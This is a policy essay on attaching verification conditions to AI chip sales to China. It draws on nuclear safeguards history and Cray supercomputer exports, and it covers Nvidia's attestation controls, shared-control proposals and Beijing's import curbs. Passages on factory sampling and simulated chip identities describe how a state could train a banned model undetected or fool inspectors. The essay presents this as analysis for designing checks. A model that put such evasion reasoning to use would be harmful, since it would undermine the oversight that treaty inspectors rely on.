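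American officials had not planned any of this as preparation for the NPT. In the early 1960s they thought of IAEA safeguards as a stopgap until there was a disarmament agreement. This supports selling verified chips to some extent, since it means routines built for trade can be useful in a treaty that nobody has yet designed. It gives much less reason to think officials can predict which routines a treaty will need.

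### Why the Soviet Union changed its mind

The Soviet Union opposed IAEA safeguards until June 1963, when its representative surprised the agency's board by supporting them. The NPT system could hardly have worked without this change. American sales contributed little to the change directly, since the United States was not selling reactors under inspection to the Soviet Union.

Fischer considers several explanations for Moscow's support for inspections, including better relations with Washington after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He has "no doubt" that the underlying cause was Soviet concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme, which Moscow wanted inspected.

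The two rivals then cooperated on a safeguards system that applied mainly to other countries. The NPT does not require the states it recognises as nuclear powers to accept safeguards. The United States later volunteered civilian plants for inspection, but it excluded activities of direct national security significance and could withdraw any plant that became associated with such activities.

A close AI equivalent of the NPT would be an agreement between the United States and China on chips in third countries. Both governments might want to know that no smaller state or criminal group was secretly training a dangerous model, and both have companies that could supply chips on agreed conditions. Verified sales to Malaysia or the Gulf states would be better preparation for such a treaty than sales to China. But this agreement would not limit the two largest AI programmes, which the main treaty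 proposals aim to restrain.

Another explanation for the Soviet change is regret about helping China. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader at the time, later claimed that his government had given Chinese engineers almost everything they asked for, and that a prototype bomb was already packed for shipment when Moscow cancelled the delivery. Fischer warns that Khrushchev is not always a reliable witness, but Soviet help certainly contributed to China's bomb programme, and the two countries had become enemies by the time China tested its first bomb in 1964. This is the nearest nuclear parallel to selling advanced technology to a rival, and it ended badly for the supplier. However, the transfer had no meaningful verification, so it is weak evidence about sales that come with working checks.

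### How a Canadian reactor contributed to India's bomb

In April 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, as foreign aid. The United States provided the heavy water, which allows this type of reactor to run on natural uranium. *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive summary of the agreement, records India's promise to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but nobody had settled how to check that promise.

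Canada tried to add checks in February 1960, when it agreed to provide fuel. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) describes the terms that a Canadian diplomat, Harry Williamson, showed an American official that April. India would inspect itself and audit the fuel once a year. Canada could request a joint audit, but the two countries would then have to write the report together. The audit would count only plutonium from Canadian fuel, even though the letter setting out these terms also stated that nobody could tell it apart from plutonium made with Indian fuel.

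The American official, Robert Winfree, told Williamson that this meant Canada had no safeguards. Williamson said off the record that Canada had become "so enmeshed" in the project that it had to accept the best terms it could get. If Canada had refused, India would have completed the reactor with its own fuel, and Canadians feared that a failure would damage their country's reputation. Winfree also worried that other countries would ask for equally weak terms if they learned of the deal.

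Canada lost most of its bargaining power by committing to the reactor before agreeing on inspections, which is another reason to settle the terms of inspections before shipping AI chips. The competition that Winfree feared could also return, because a company that wants to sell chips has reason to offer easier checks than its rivals.

An inspection of the reactor gave some warning of what was coming. In 1968 Canadian inspectors found that India had kept fuel in CIRUS for only a short time. According to Firstpost, which cites a declassified telegram, this meant the fuel could yield up to 12 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year. That is enough for about two bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

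India and its suppliers disagreed about whether a "peaceful" explosion would break the rules. The American contract for the heavy water limited it to "research into and use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". In a telegram, the State Department (1970) told its embassy in New Delhi that the United States would not count any nuclear explosive as peaceful. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, also warned India directly. India never accepted this reading, and on 18 May 1974 it carried out what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from CIRUS.

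*The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes the American side. The timing of the test surprised Washington, partly because intelligence agencies had given the subject a low priority. But American and Canadian officials had known for years that India could probably build a nuclear device. Their main difficulty was that the contracts were vague and included no penalty that India feared. When Canada stopped supplying fuel and equipment after the test, the Soviet Union took its place.

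The IAEA later closed the loophole. Until 1975, its agreements with countries outside the NPT prohibited only "military" uses of safeguarded supplies. In negotiations with Spain that year, the agency got a written assurance that the prohibition also covered all nuclear explosives, and it put an explicit ban in later agreements. An AI chip licence that forbids "military use" without defining it has a similar weakness, because the same AI model can write software for a bank or an army.

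### The suppliers' group and the Tarapur dispute

After India's test, seven governments formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG): the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, Japan and West Germany. The group's *Why was the NSG created?* traces the NSG's origin to the realisation that buyers could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The group's 1975 guidelines listed goods that a supplier should sell only under IAEA safeguards. They also called for restraint in selling technology for enriching uranium or recovering plutonium.

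French officials feared that countries without a nuclear industry would see the group as a "cartel", which became a lasting objection to it, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, persuaded France to join by promising that the group would decide only by consensus, so the members adopted rules that even the most reluctant of them could accept. They stopped meeting in 1978 because they disagreed about what to do next, and resumed only after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme in the early 1990s.

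The group grew out of conditional sales and brought Washington and Moscow together during the Cold War. But its founders were all suppliers, and their customers had no part in writing its rules. If the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands coordinated the conditions on AI chip sales without China, they would probably face the same complaint. Chinese officials would have good reason to see the result as an extension of export controls.

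Safeguards on the technology itself were also hard to enforce. West Germany sold Brazil a uranium enrichment process under IAEA safeguards in the mid-1970s. Fischer cites reports that Brazilian engineers learned from it how to handle uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive gas, and used that knowledge in a separate enrichment programme that nobody inspected. Engineers in China trained through verified chip sales could likewise use what they learned to get around the checks.

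India's dispute with the United States over fuel lasted longer than the one with Canada. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for two power reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, for 30 years. The reactors were under safeguards, but other Indian plants were not. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 then made comprehensive safeguards a condition of nuclear cooperation agreements with countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states, and gave Congress a role in reviewing export licences (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

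India refused to accept safeguards on all its plants and insisted that the United States honour the original contract. President Carter approved more fuel in 1980 despite strong opposition in Congress, and in 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over the supply. Indian officials could reasonably conclude that a new act of Congress could override even a long contract with Washington. Companies that lost their validated end-user status for plants in China have similarly learned that Washington can change the terms of supply.

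The inspections outlasted the American supply. At the end of 1995, the IAEA still applied its older, contract-based safeguards to certain plants in India, Pakistan, Israel and Cuba. This is a strong reason to involve a neutral agency early. If only American officials inspect a chip in China, the checks could easily end with the next trade dispute, whereas an agency with its own agreement would have a better chance of continuing.

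### What happened to the supercomputers

The United States also sold computers under safeguards during the Cold War. In the 1980s India wanted an American supercomputer to predict the monsoon. The machine could make a 10-day forecast in five hours, while weaker ones took more than 150. It could also help design nuclear weapons, and Washington feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier.

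The two governments negotiated for a year without agreeing on the safeguards. The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, but India argued that this would infringe its sovereignty. *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (Christian Science Monitor, December 1986) reports that Washington was widely believed to have dropped both demands. India was also considering a Japanese supercomputer, and the United States and Japan had agreed on ground rules for competing over the sale. India could therefore bargain for easier terms, unlike a country that depended on American uranium.

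India had asked for a Cray X-MP/24, with two processors, but the final agreement in October 1987 gave it the weaker X-MP/14, with one, for about $20 million. The Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987) shows that a member of India's upper house soon asked why the government had accepted an inferior machine. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports that, at the same time, the two governments signed a second agreement with guidelines for future American computer exports to India. The second agreement was useful for trade, but it did not limit what either country could compute.

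The United States restricted access to the computer after delivery. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, say that it stayed under direct American security at the weather centre in New Delhi until 1994, and that India could not use it for nuclear or space research. The guards seem to have been strict. *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021), a page on the history of Cray's machines, reports that company officials pointed to complaints in the Indian press about "American highhandedness" after aeronautical engineers were refused access.

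That is decent evidence that the access rules worked at least once, though it comes from the company that sold the machine. It does not show what the authorised users were calculating. Guarding one computer in one building was also much simpler than monitoring 10,000 chips that many customers can use over a network.

When Cray wanted to sell a networked supercomputer to Israeli universities, the Commerce and State Departments supported the sale, while the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the arms control agency opposed it. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* quotes an official who thought safeguards were "impossible with such wide access". Cray argued that people designing a bomb would not risk putting their data on an open network.

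The Department of Energy then changed its vote. It supported the large shared machine but opposed several smaller ones, because scientists working on a bomb would be less likely to be caught if they used a small computer of their own. This suggests that a large commercial cloud of AI chips might be easier to monitor than a collection of private clusters, if its operator keeps reliable records.

### Did the conditions last, and did they push India to build its own?

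Security plans became a routine part of supercomputer exports in the 1990s, and American officials published a sample plan for exporters to follow. But the conditions covered fewer machines as computers improved. Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes a sale that an American review group had rejected because the site was off-limits to inspectors. The rejection was reversed when a new policy stopped classifying computers below 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) as supercomputers, which meant the machine no longer needed a security plan or a site that inspectors could visit.

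The US government had little choice but to keep raising its limits. In 1995 it classed a 2,000 MTOPS machine as a high-performance computer. A few years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected single chips to pass that level by late 1999 or early 2000. Congress tried to slow this loosening by requiring checks on high-performance computers after shipment, but the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* notes that some critics doubted whether these safeguards worked.

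India's own computer industry grew at the same time, which Martin and Raghuram link directly to the terms of the sale. Because the United States had barred nuclear and space researchers from the Cray, India's main nuclear research centre and a defence research group built their own supercomputers. Other institutes followed, including the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which had sold 30 of its PARAM machines since 1991, four of them abroad.

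The sale therefore did not keep India dependent. The people Washington most wanted to keep away from the Cray had the strongest reason to build an alternative, and no verification scheme covered the machines they built. India might well have developed supercomputers anyway, since its government wanted a domestic industry. Its task was also easier than China's is now, because its engineers could build powerful computers from foreign processors, while China is trying to make the processors themselves.

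By 1996 the American embargo had loosened and Cray's new owner was looking for customers in India. The head of the Indian centre, Vijay Bhatkar, now suspected that the Americans wanted to stop a domestic industry from developing. Beijing could read an offer of H200s the same way, which would give it a reason to restrict imports however mild the verification terms.

### How AI chips compare

| | Nuclear supplies | Supercomputers | AI chips for China |
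|---|---|---|---|
| Was the buyer a rival? | Usually a client or ally | Usually a friendly or non-aligned state | Yes, the main rival |
| Did it have substitutes? | Few at first, especially for enriched uranium | Japanese machines, then its own | Huawei's chips, weaker but improving |
| How long do the goods last? | Decades | Several years, but soon outdated | Several years |
| Does misuse leave physical traces? | Often | No | No |
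| Did a neutral agency stand ready? | The IAEA, from 1957 | No | No |

AI chips resemble supercomputers much more than reactors. They do worse than nuclear supplies on all five points, for reasons that affect how a conditional sale would have to work.

The American government could move its customers from American inspectors to IAEA inspectors because it controlled supplies they needed. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, which gives the supplier repeated chances to renew or tighten its terms. An H200 chip needs no such deliveries once it is running, so the seller's best opportunity to demand verification is before shipment. Even then, China's domestic chips weaken the seller's leverage.

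Nuclear reactors last much longer than AI chips. CIRUS ran from 1960 until 2010, according to the National Security Archive, so one careless contract mattered for half a century. Congress allowed peaceful nuclear exports 14 years before the NPT opened for signature. If an AI treaty took equally long after the first H200 sales, it would arrive in 2040. An owner who replaced chips every four years would have replaced them three times by then, leaving almost none of the original hardware for the treaty to monitor.

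However, the NPT mainly reused people, procedures and legal text, which can outlast the goods they were first needed for. The short life of chips is therefore a weaker objection to practising verification than to relying on the chips themselves. Because chips don't last long, a mistake in an H200 contract would also do harm for a shorter time than Canada's mistake did.

Nuclear inspection was possible long before modern electronics because nuclear work leaves physical traces. In 1968, inspectors could tell from the condition of the fuel that India's CIRUS reactor was capable of making weapons-grade plutonium, without anyone having to admit it. Computing leaves no such evidence on an AI chip, and it left none on the Cray supercomputer sold to India, so the United States guarded access to the machine instead.

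Nuclear inspectors also know roughly how often they need to visit. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse explain that inspectors can use a country's uranium stocks and enrichment plants to work out its "breakout time", the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. AI has no mature equivalent, because nobody can reliably predict what a given amount of computing will produce. A treaty could avoid some of this uncertainty by limiting the size of training runs, but 10,000 H200s could reach the draft treaty's limit in little more than a day. Occasional visits like those that worked for reactors would be far too infrequent without continuous monitoring in between.

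The lack of a neutral agency is the only disadvantage that governments could remedy. The IAEA had no safeguards system when it opened and took more than three years to adopt one. But it already had the legal right to take over checks from a supplier, and Japan asked it to do so as early as 1958. The United States agreed to hand them over "when the Agency is prepared to undertake this service". A chip licence could also promise to hand checks over to a future international body, though this would mean little to Beijing unless the two governments had also begun to discuss what that body would be.

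## Does the seller stay in control, and could control be shared?

The United States could hand its reactor inspections to the IAEA by changing some contracts. Handing over control of an AI chip is harder because part of that control is built into the chip. Nvidia gives each chip a secret identity at the factory, and the chip's security processors accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Engineers could design future chips that several governments control together. Nvidia and the US government could share some, but not all, of their control over the H200s already in China, though they may not want to.

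### Where control sits after a sale

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's H100, describes how a chip of this generation proves its identity. Only one security processor inside the chip can read the key that Nvidia builds in at the factory. When the chip starts, it combines a secret with measurements of its firmware to make a second key, which it uses to sign its reports. A chain of certificates, which are signed statements that a key is genuine, links this second key to Nvidia's root certificate.

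To check a report, a verifier asks one Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. Another Nvidia service supplies the measurements that genuine firmware should produce.

Buyers who run the checking software themselves still depend on Nvidia. Intel offers a local verifier for Nvidia's chips, but the verifier gets the reference measurements and the certificate status from Nvidia. Nvidia announced that users would need an account and an access key for these services from 15 August 2025. Each status request identifies the certificate being checked, according to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, so the company could learn which account is checking which chip and when, though it would not learn what the chip was computing. An owner who never used attestation would not need to contact these services.

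| Point of control | What the seller could learn | What the seller could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Root-of-trust keys | Which chips are genuine | Recognition of a chip as genuine |
| Firmware updates | Whatever the firmware records and can send out | Security fixes and new features |
| Servers for reports | Which account checks which chip, when, and its firmware version | Certificate status and reference measurements |
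| Repairs and spare parts | Which chips fail, and who still has them | Replacements |
| Licence for the next shipment | The buyer's security, customer screening and remote users | More chips |

Nvidia controls the keys, firmware and servers, while the US government controls the licences. Repairs involve both, because a replacement chip sent to China is subject to American export rules. Nvidia has added a way to repair certain memory faults in some Hopper chips, so their owners depend slightly less on replacements.

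Revoking a certificate does not switch a chip off. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to stop using the affected device or software and get a replacement, but the chip can presumably still do ordinary work, even though it can't prove what it is. Under a treaty, revocation could shut chips down, because the draft agreement requires members to power down chips whose use nobody can verify. If Nvidia alone could revoke certificates, it could force Chinese data centres to shut down working chips.

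Chinese inspectors checking American data centres would also depend on Nvidia. Whoever controls the certificates could, in principle, give a valid identity to a device that is not a real chip. An American site could then answer inspectors with simulated chips while the real ones did something else.

Firmware is difficult for outsiders to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* draws on Nvidia's open-source driver, but it can only infer what the chip's security processors do from intercepted messages. It also reports a scan of the H100's control registers, which hold the chip's settings, with security mode switched on. The chip hid almost all of them, but 1,042 locations still returned values, and Nvidia has published little about what the registers do. Chinese reviewers could not rule out a hidden function, although these findings are not evidence of one, and Beijing has already raised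 security concerns about Nvidia's chips.

Newer hardware has not changed who controls the keys. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a security mode that also encrypts the links between chips, so a sealed job can now use several chips. Attestation still depends on the manufacturer's root of trust.

Switching to Chinese chips would only change which company is in control. In *Ascend-CC* (2024), a research design for secure computing on Huawei's Ascend chips, the chip vendor embeds the root key and signs the firmware. American inspectors would therefore have to trust Huawei, just as Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia if its chips were used.

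Some checks need no vendor key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying a chip by small differences in its memory timing and testing its claimed location against network evidence. The method is better at ruling out a false location than at establishing the true one, and it does not show what the chip is computing. Inspectors could still use it as an independent check on a report that Nvidia had vouched for.

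### The gatekeeping objection

Fudan University's complaint of "one-way transparency" was about the withdrawn American draft rule for buyers worldwide, not the H200 sales to China. According to leaked accounts, the draft would have let buyers order up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors with fewer formalities. Larger projects would have needed prior approval, and Fudan's authors expected that applicants would have to disclose their customers and the architecture of their models. For more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances and the buyer to invest in American AI.

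The Fudan authors concluded that the United States was making itself a "gatekeeper of global AI infrastructure", able to decide which countries and companies could build large computing centres.

These objections are stronger when the buyer is a rival. Under a treaty, both sides would open their data centres, agree what inspectors may look for, and see the results. When checks are a condition of sale, only the buyer has to open its data centres. The seller writes the rules, decides whether the buyer has broken them, and can respond by refusing the next shipment. It is also the government most likely to use the information against the buyer. Chinese officials might come to see verification as American supervision, and be less willing to accept treaty inspections than if the sales had never taken place.

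An August 2025 letter to the commerce secretary from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), shows how the checks could serve that purpose. Moolenaar wanted to keep China dependent on American hardware while holding its total compute to 10 percent of the American total. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would allow only chips slightly better than the best China could mass-produce, and could approve or refuse each licence according to its effect on China's total compute.

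Moolenaar's letter proposed basing the limit on annual intelligence assessments. A register of verified chips would make those assessments more accurate, so Chinese companies that supplied data for the register would be helping Washington restrict them. He also suggested that American cloud companies log Chinese customers' jobs and stop any that attempted frontier training. A treaty inspector would want similar logs, but from both countries. This was one congressman's proposal and the January rule did not adopt it, but Beijing would have good reason to ask what other purposes the register served.

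A seller that can disable chips is more threatening than one that can only locate them. Ansari considers the political objection to disabling chips remotely more serious than the technical one, because this power gives a few chip-producing states leverage that many other states will refuse to accept. He points out that the IAEA works with its members' consent and cannot shut down their nuclear facilities remotely.

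The original Chip Security Act would have the government study ways to check a chip's workload and to impair or disable illegally acquired chips, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the bill. The study would not require chips to have these features, but buyers have to consider what a later firmware update might add. The centre also recalls the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. In 1994, an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in that access system.

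The gatekeeping objection is weaker for a simple location check, which reveals little that the buyer hasn't already told the seller. Washington also has less power over China than over a country with no chip industry, as Beijing showed in 2026 by holding back H200s that its companies had ordered. But the checks most useful under a treaty, such as workload monitoring, are the ones Beijing would have most reason to refuse from a single seller.

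### Why the seller might keep control

A seller that can already monitor a rival's chips, and perhaps disable them, gives up an advantage by sharing that control. If early sales go well, the advantage grows, and the seller may become less interested in a treaty.

A model by Aarne and Petrie can test this. It compares how much a state would value an agreement that preserves the balance of power with how much it would value racing for dominance. The agreement is worth 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let *W* be the value of winning, *p* the state's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and *r* the risk that the race ends in one. The expected value of racing is *W* × (1 − *r*) × *p*, and the state should join the agreement if this is less than 1.

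Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value for *W* and 10 percent for *r*. If control over verified chips in China raised the American chance of winning from 70 to 80 percent, the value of racing would rise from 0.95 to 1.08. The United States would then have joined the agreement before the sales but not after them.

| Seller's chance of winning | Value of racing at 10% risk of catastrophe | At 20% risk | At 33% risk |
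|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.95: join | 0.84: join | 0.70: join |
| 80% | 1.08: stay out | 0.96: join | 0.80: join |
| 90% | 1.22: stay out | 1.08: stay out | 0.90: join |

If the risk is above one third, the seller should join no matter how likely it is to win. The general threshold is 1 − 1/*W*. (Aarne and Petrie's text gives it as 1/*W*, which does not follow from their inequality.) A government would therefore give up its control if it thought an AI race dangerous enough, and otherwise keep it.

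The ten-point increase is only an illustration. Control over a few tens of thousands of H200s would hardly change who wins. The sales would also make China stronger, which lowers the American chance of winning and gives Washington more reason to negotiate. The incentive problem arises only if control raises that chance by more than the sales lower it. With location checks alone, the United States gains little control and China still gets the compute, so the problem may not arise. The problem is most likely if the seller can switch the chips off, because the seller could then deprive China of the compute in a crisis.

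Aarne and Petrie note that the weaker side could offer concessions to make an agreement more attractive. If racing is worth 1.08 times as much to the United States as the agreement, China would have to offer concessions worth more than 8 percent of the agreement's value. It might accept more inspections than the United States does, for instance, but that would bring back the one-way transparency that the Fudan researchers object to.

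The model probably makes joining look too attractive, because it values defeat by a rival at 0, no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most governments would prefer defeat to catastrophe, and giving defeat a higher value would make racing more attractive.

The nuclear record suggests a way to reduce the conflict. When the United States transferred its inspections to the IAEA, it kept its main source of leverage because it still supplied the fuel its customers needed. It could likewise let a joint body receive reports from chips in China while keeping the right to refuse future sales. Washington would find this much easier to accept than sharing every point of control at once, but Beijing would still face much of the gatekeeping problem.

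### Three routes to a design both sides trust

For chips that nobody has built yet, Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to produce a security device that rivals could trust.

In the first approach, international experts review an existing design and ask its makers to justify every choice. This would work best for firmware and the logical layout of a security processor, which reviewers can check after the design is finished. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for a root of trust. To review Nvidia's current system this way, experts would need access to firmware that the company keeps secret.

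The second route is for the two countries to design new hardware together. Aarne and Petrie think this may be necessary for the sealed enclosure that protects the device from tampering, because physical defences are hard to review. If engineers from both countries had to explain each choice as they made it, either side would find it harder to hide a weakness.

Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own security processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then make the device give a false report without the other's processor producing a different output. Other countries could also trust the device if they believed the two blocs were not secretly cooperating. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the extra parts might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

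Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the two processors' outputs, though each bloc could build its own enclosure, with one nested inside the other. A bloc could also stop the other's chips by deliberately making its own processor give a different output. Duplicate processors therefore protect against false reports much better than against deliberate shutdowns.

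### Who would approve new rules

A shared device would need updates as AI changed. Aarne and Petrie propose requiring every government in a small group to sign an update before the chips accept it. The manufacturer would put these governments' public keys, which the device uses to check signatures, into the security processor during assembly. Each update would expire after perhaps three months, and a device without a new one would lock, so nobody could keep using the old rules indefinitely.

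But a government could then shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let some of the governments, such as a majority, extend the current version.

Majority extension works only with three or more governments. If only the United States and China take part, an extension must require one signature or both. If one is enough, either government could agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Two of Aarne and Petrie's remedies would make this harder to hide. Chips could report which version they are running, and each government could keep its signing key in a device that numbers every signature. If both must sign, either government can still shut the system down by refusing. A chip whose rules had expired could fall back to small computing jobs instead of locking, but Aarne and Petrie think this would be very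 difficult to build into early versions.

A chip could accept an operating licence from any one of several major states, so disabling it would require all of them to refuse. The United States could not then disable China's chips on its own, because China could license them. But China could also keep licensing chips used to violate the treaty, so other governments would have to punish the violation another way, such as by stopping sales.

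These proposals for shared control are outlines rather than working systems. Ansari finds no detailed design for sharing the power to disable chips. It is also unsettled who would hold the keys for joint approval of training runs and what would happen if a government did not respond.

### How well would production checks work?

A trusted design doesn't help if the factory builds something else. Aarne and Petrie propose that each bloc keep a representative at the factory, and that someone other than the manufacturer test every security processor. Customers would receive devices at random, so a government that had sabotaged a batch could not be sure of getting the sabotaged devices. Inspectors would also examine about one in 1,000 finished devices in great detail.

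As calculated earlier, such a sample has about a 63 percent chance, or 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, provided the examination always finds the flaw. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote labels this formula as the chance of sampling none of them, though it uses the 63 percent correctly.)

A cheater might not need 1,000 devices. For each number of H200s, the table shows the chance of detection and the time they would need to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

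| Compromised devices | Chance of catching at least one | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 32 years |
| 100 | 10% | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 63% | 12 days |
| 3,000 | 95% | 4 days |

A government with 100 compromised devices could finish a banned run in about four months, and inspectors who sampled 0.1 percent of all production would have a 90 percent chance of missing every one of them. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, they would have to examine about 3 percent. Sampling would do even less to prevent the theft of a finished model, because one compromised device may be enough. The representatives at the factory, the tests on every processor and later inspections of data centres would have to catch most small-scale sabotage.

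### Terms that would make a handover easier

The H200s already in China can't benefit from joint production checks, but a contract could still prepare for some of the seller's control to move to a joint body. Contracts for later chips could go further.

| Contract term | Could it cover H200s already sold? | Closest precedent or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Several parties hold the firmware-signing key | Partly | Aarne and Petrie's shared approval of updates |
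| The seller publishes the firmware | Yes | Open-source security processors |
| Reports move to a joint body when a treaty takes effect | Yes | American reactor contracts that named the IAEA |
| The seller supports verification for the chip's whole life | Yes | None for AI chips |
| Some American chips undergo the same checks | Yes | Civilian American reactors opened to the IAEA |

No government is known to have proposed any of these terms for AI chips. The January rule does not include them, and the Chip Security Act would send information only to the US Commerce Department. The nearest thing to official interest is Aarne and Petrie's study, which the British government's research agency ARIA commissioned.

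Nvidia could in principle share its signing key even for existing chips. An H200 checks only whether a signature is valid, not how many parties helped make it. Nvidia could therefore split the key into parts and give some to others, so that it could sign new firmware only with their help. Chinese officials would have to trust that Nvidia had not kept a complete copy. For a new chip, the parties could avoid this problem by creating the parts together.

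If Nvidia published its firmware, reviewers could search it for hidden functions and compare it with the measurements in a chip's reports. Neither check would reveal a flaw in the circuits that make the measurements, and publication would expose valuable technology to competitors, including Huawei.

Moving the reports to a joint body would achieve little if Nvidia still decided which certificates were valid. The body would also need the certificate records and reference measurements, and a guarantee that Nvidia would keep supplying new records and measurements. Nvidia's current terms for researchers fall far short of that guarantee because the company provides its free attestation service "AS-IS", without enterprise support (Nvidia, 2025).

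Applying the same checks to some American chips would be the best early test of whether the United States means to share control. Companies sell the same chips in the United States, so an American data centre could join without new hardware. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy considers this overlap dangerous, because a flaw in the checks would expose American users as well. But the overlap would reassure Beijing, because it would give the United States a reason not to leave such flaws in place. Chinese inspectors would also get their first practice in checking an American site.

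The seller would have to commit to these terms before the first shipment, because it may have more reason to keep control once many verified chips are in use. A promise might not be enough, as India found when Congress changed the conditions for supplying fuel to its Tarapur plant. Nvidia could deposit its firmware code, reference measurements and part of the signing key with a neutral institution, which would release them to the joint body when a treaty took effect. Congress could later stop Nvidia from supplying updates, but it could not easily take back what the institution already held.

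## Has conditional selling made Beijing more or less willing to negotiate?

Chinese officials objected to tracking functions in American AI chips before any American rule required them. They have since limited purchases of several Nvidia products, including the H200s that Washington licensed. Beijing has also agreed to discuss AI risks with the United States. There is little sign that the sales led to these talks, since the two governments agreed to them when few H200s had reached China and kept talking after Washington tightened its controls. Beijing has, however, cited the proposals to track exported chips as a reason to distrust the chips.

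### The dispute over the H20

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington let sales of the H20 resume, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor" risks. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system.

The agency gave two grounds in its notice: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy, and told Nvidia to submit evidence. The notice contained no technical findings.

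The lawmakers' proposal was presumably the Chip Security Act, introduced that May. Congress had not passed it, and no H20 was known to have the functions it called for. The verification proposal alone made Chinese officials suspicious of the chips, or at least gave them a reason they could state in public.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In early August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post opposing kill switches in any chip, arguing that hackers would exploit them. A commentary in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, said Nvidia would have to offer convincing proof of security to regain Chinese users' trust.

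Neither side could settle the matter, since the regulator had shown no backdoor and Nvidia keeps its firmware secret.

The dispute also forced Nvidia, the company best placed to build verification features, to campaign publicly against the most powerful of those features to keep its Chinese customers. Its denial did not rule out milder checks such as attestation, but customers who have just heard about backdoors may not distinguish between the two.

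### From Lutnick's remark to the import limits

Lutnick made his comment about getting Chinese developers "addicted" in a television interview on 15 July 2025. The Financial Times reported in August that some senior Chinese leaders found it insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and the regulator's notice did not mention Lutnick.

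His remark probably affected the timing of the restrictions more than their direction, since they soon covered other products. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Reuters reported in November that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 percent complete.

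Then the government relaxed its position a little. Reuters reported in late January 2026 that Beijing had approved imports of several hundred thousand H200s, mainly for large internet companies. But hardly any had arrived by July, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000.

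Some H200 chips reached China in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing required companies to keep most of their US-licensed allowance of chips outside the mainland.

Chinese companies wanted more H200s. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s. That was roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to The AZB's *600,000 Nvidia H200 Chips Await Shipment to China Amid Beijing's Import Curbs*.

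Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that there was a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips. He was probably right about the Chinese government's aim. But the chip's price tripled, which would have been unlikely if Chinese companies had lost interest in it.

### Security, industry or bargaining?

Beijing might have limited these purchases because it feared hidden functions, wanted to protect Huawei and other domestic makers, or wanted something from Washington, and each motive would lead to different behaviour.

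| What to look for | Security fears | Industrial policy | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips without tracking features | Beijing admits them | Beijing limits them too | It depends on the state of the talks |
| A convincing outside review of the firmware | Purchases resume | Little changes | Little changes |
| When the limits loosen | After security fixes | When Chinese chips run short | After American concessions |
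| Which uses Beijing allows | The least sensitive | Those that Chinese chips serve badly | No clear pattern |

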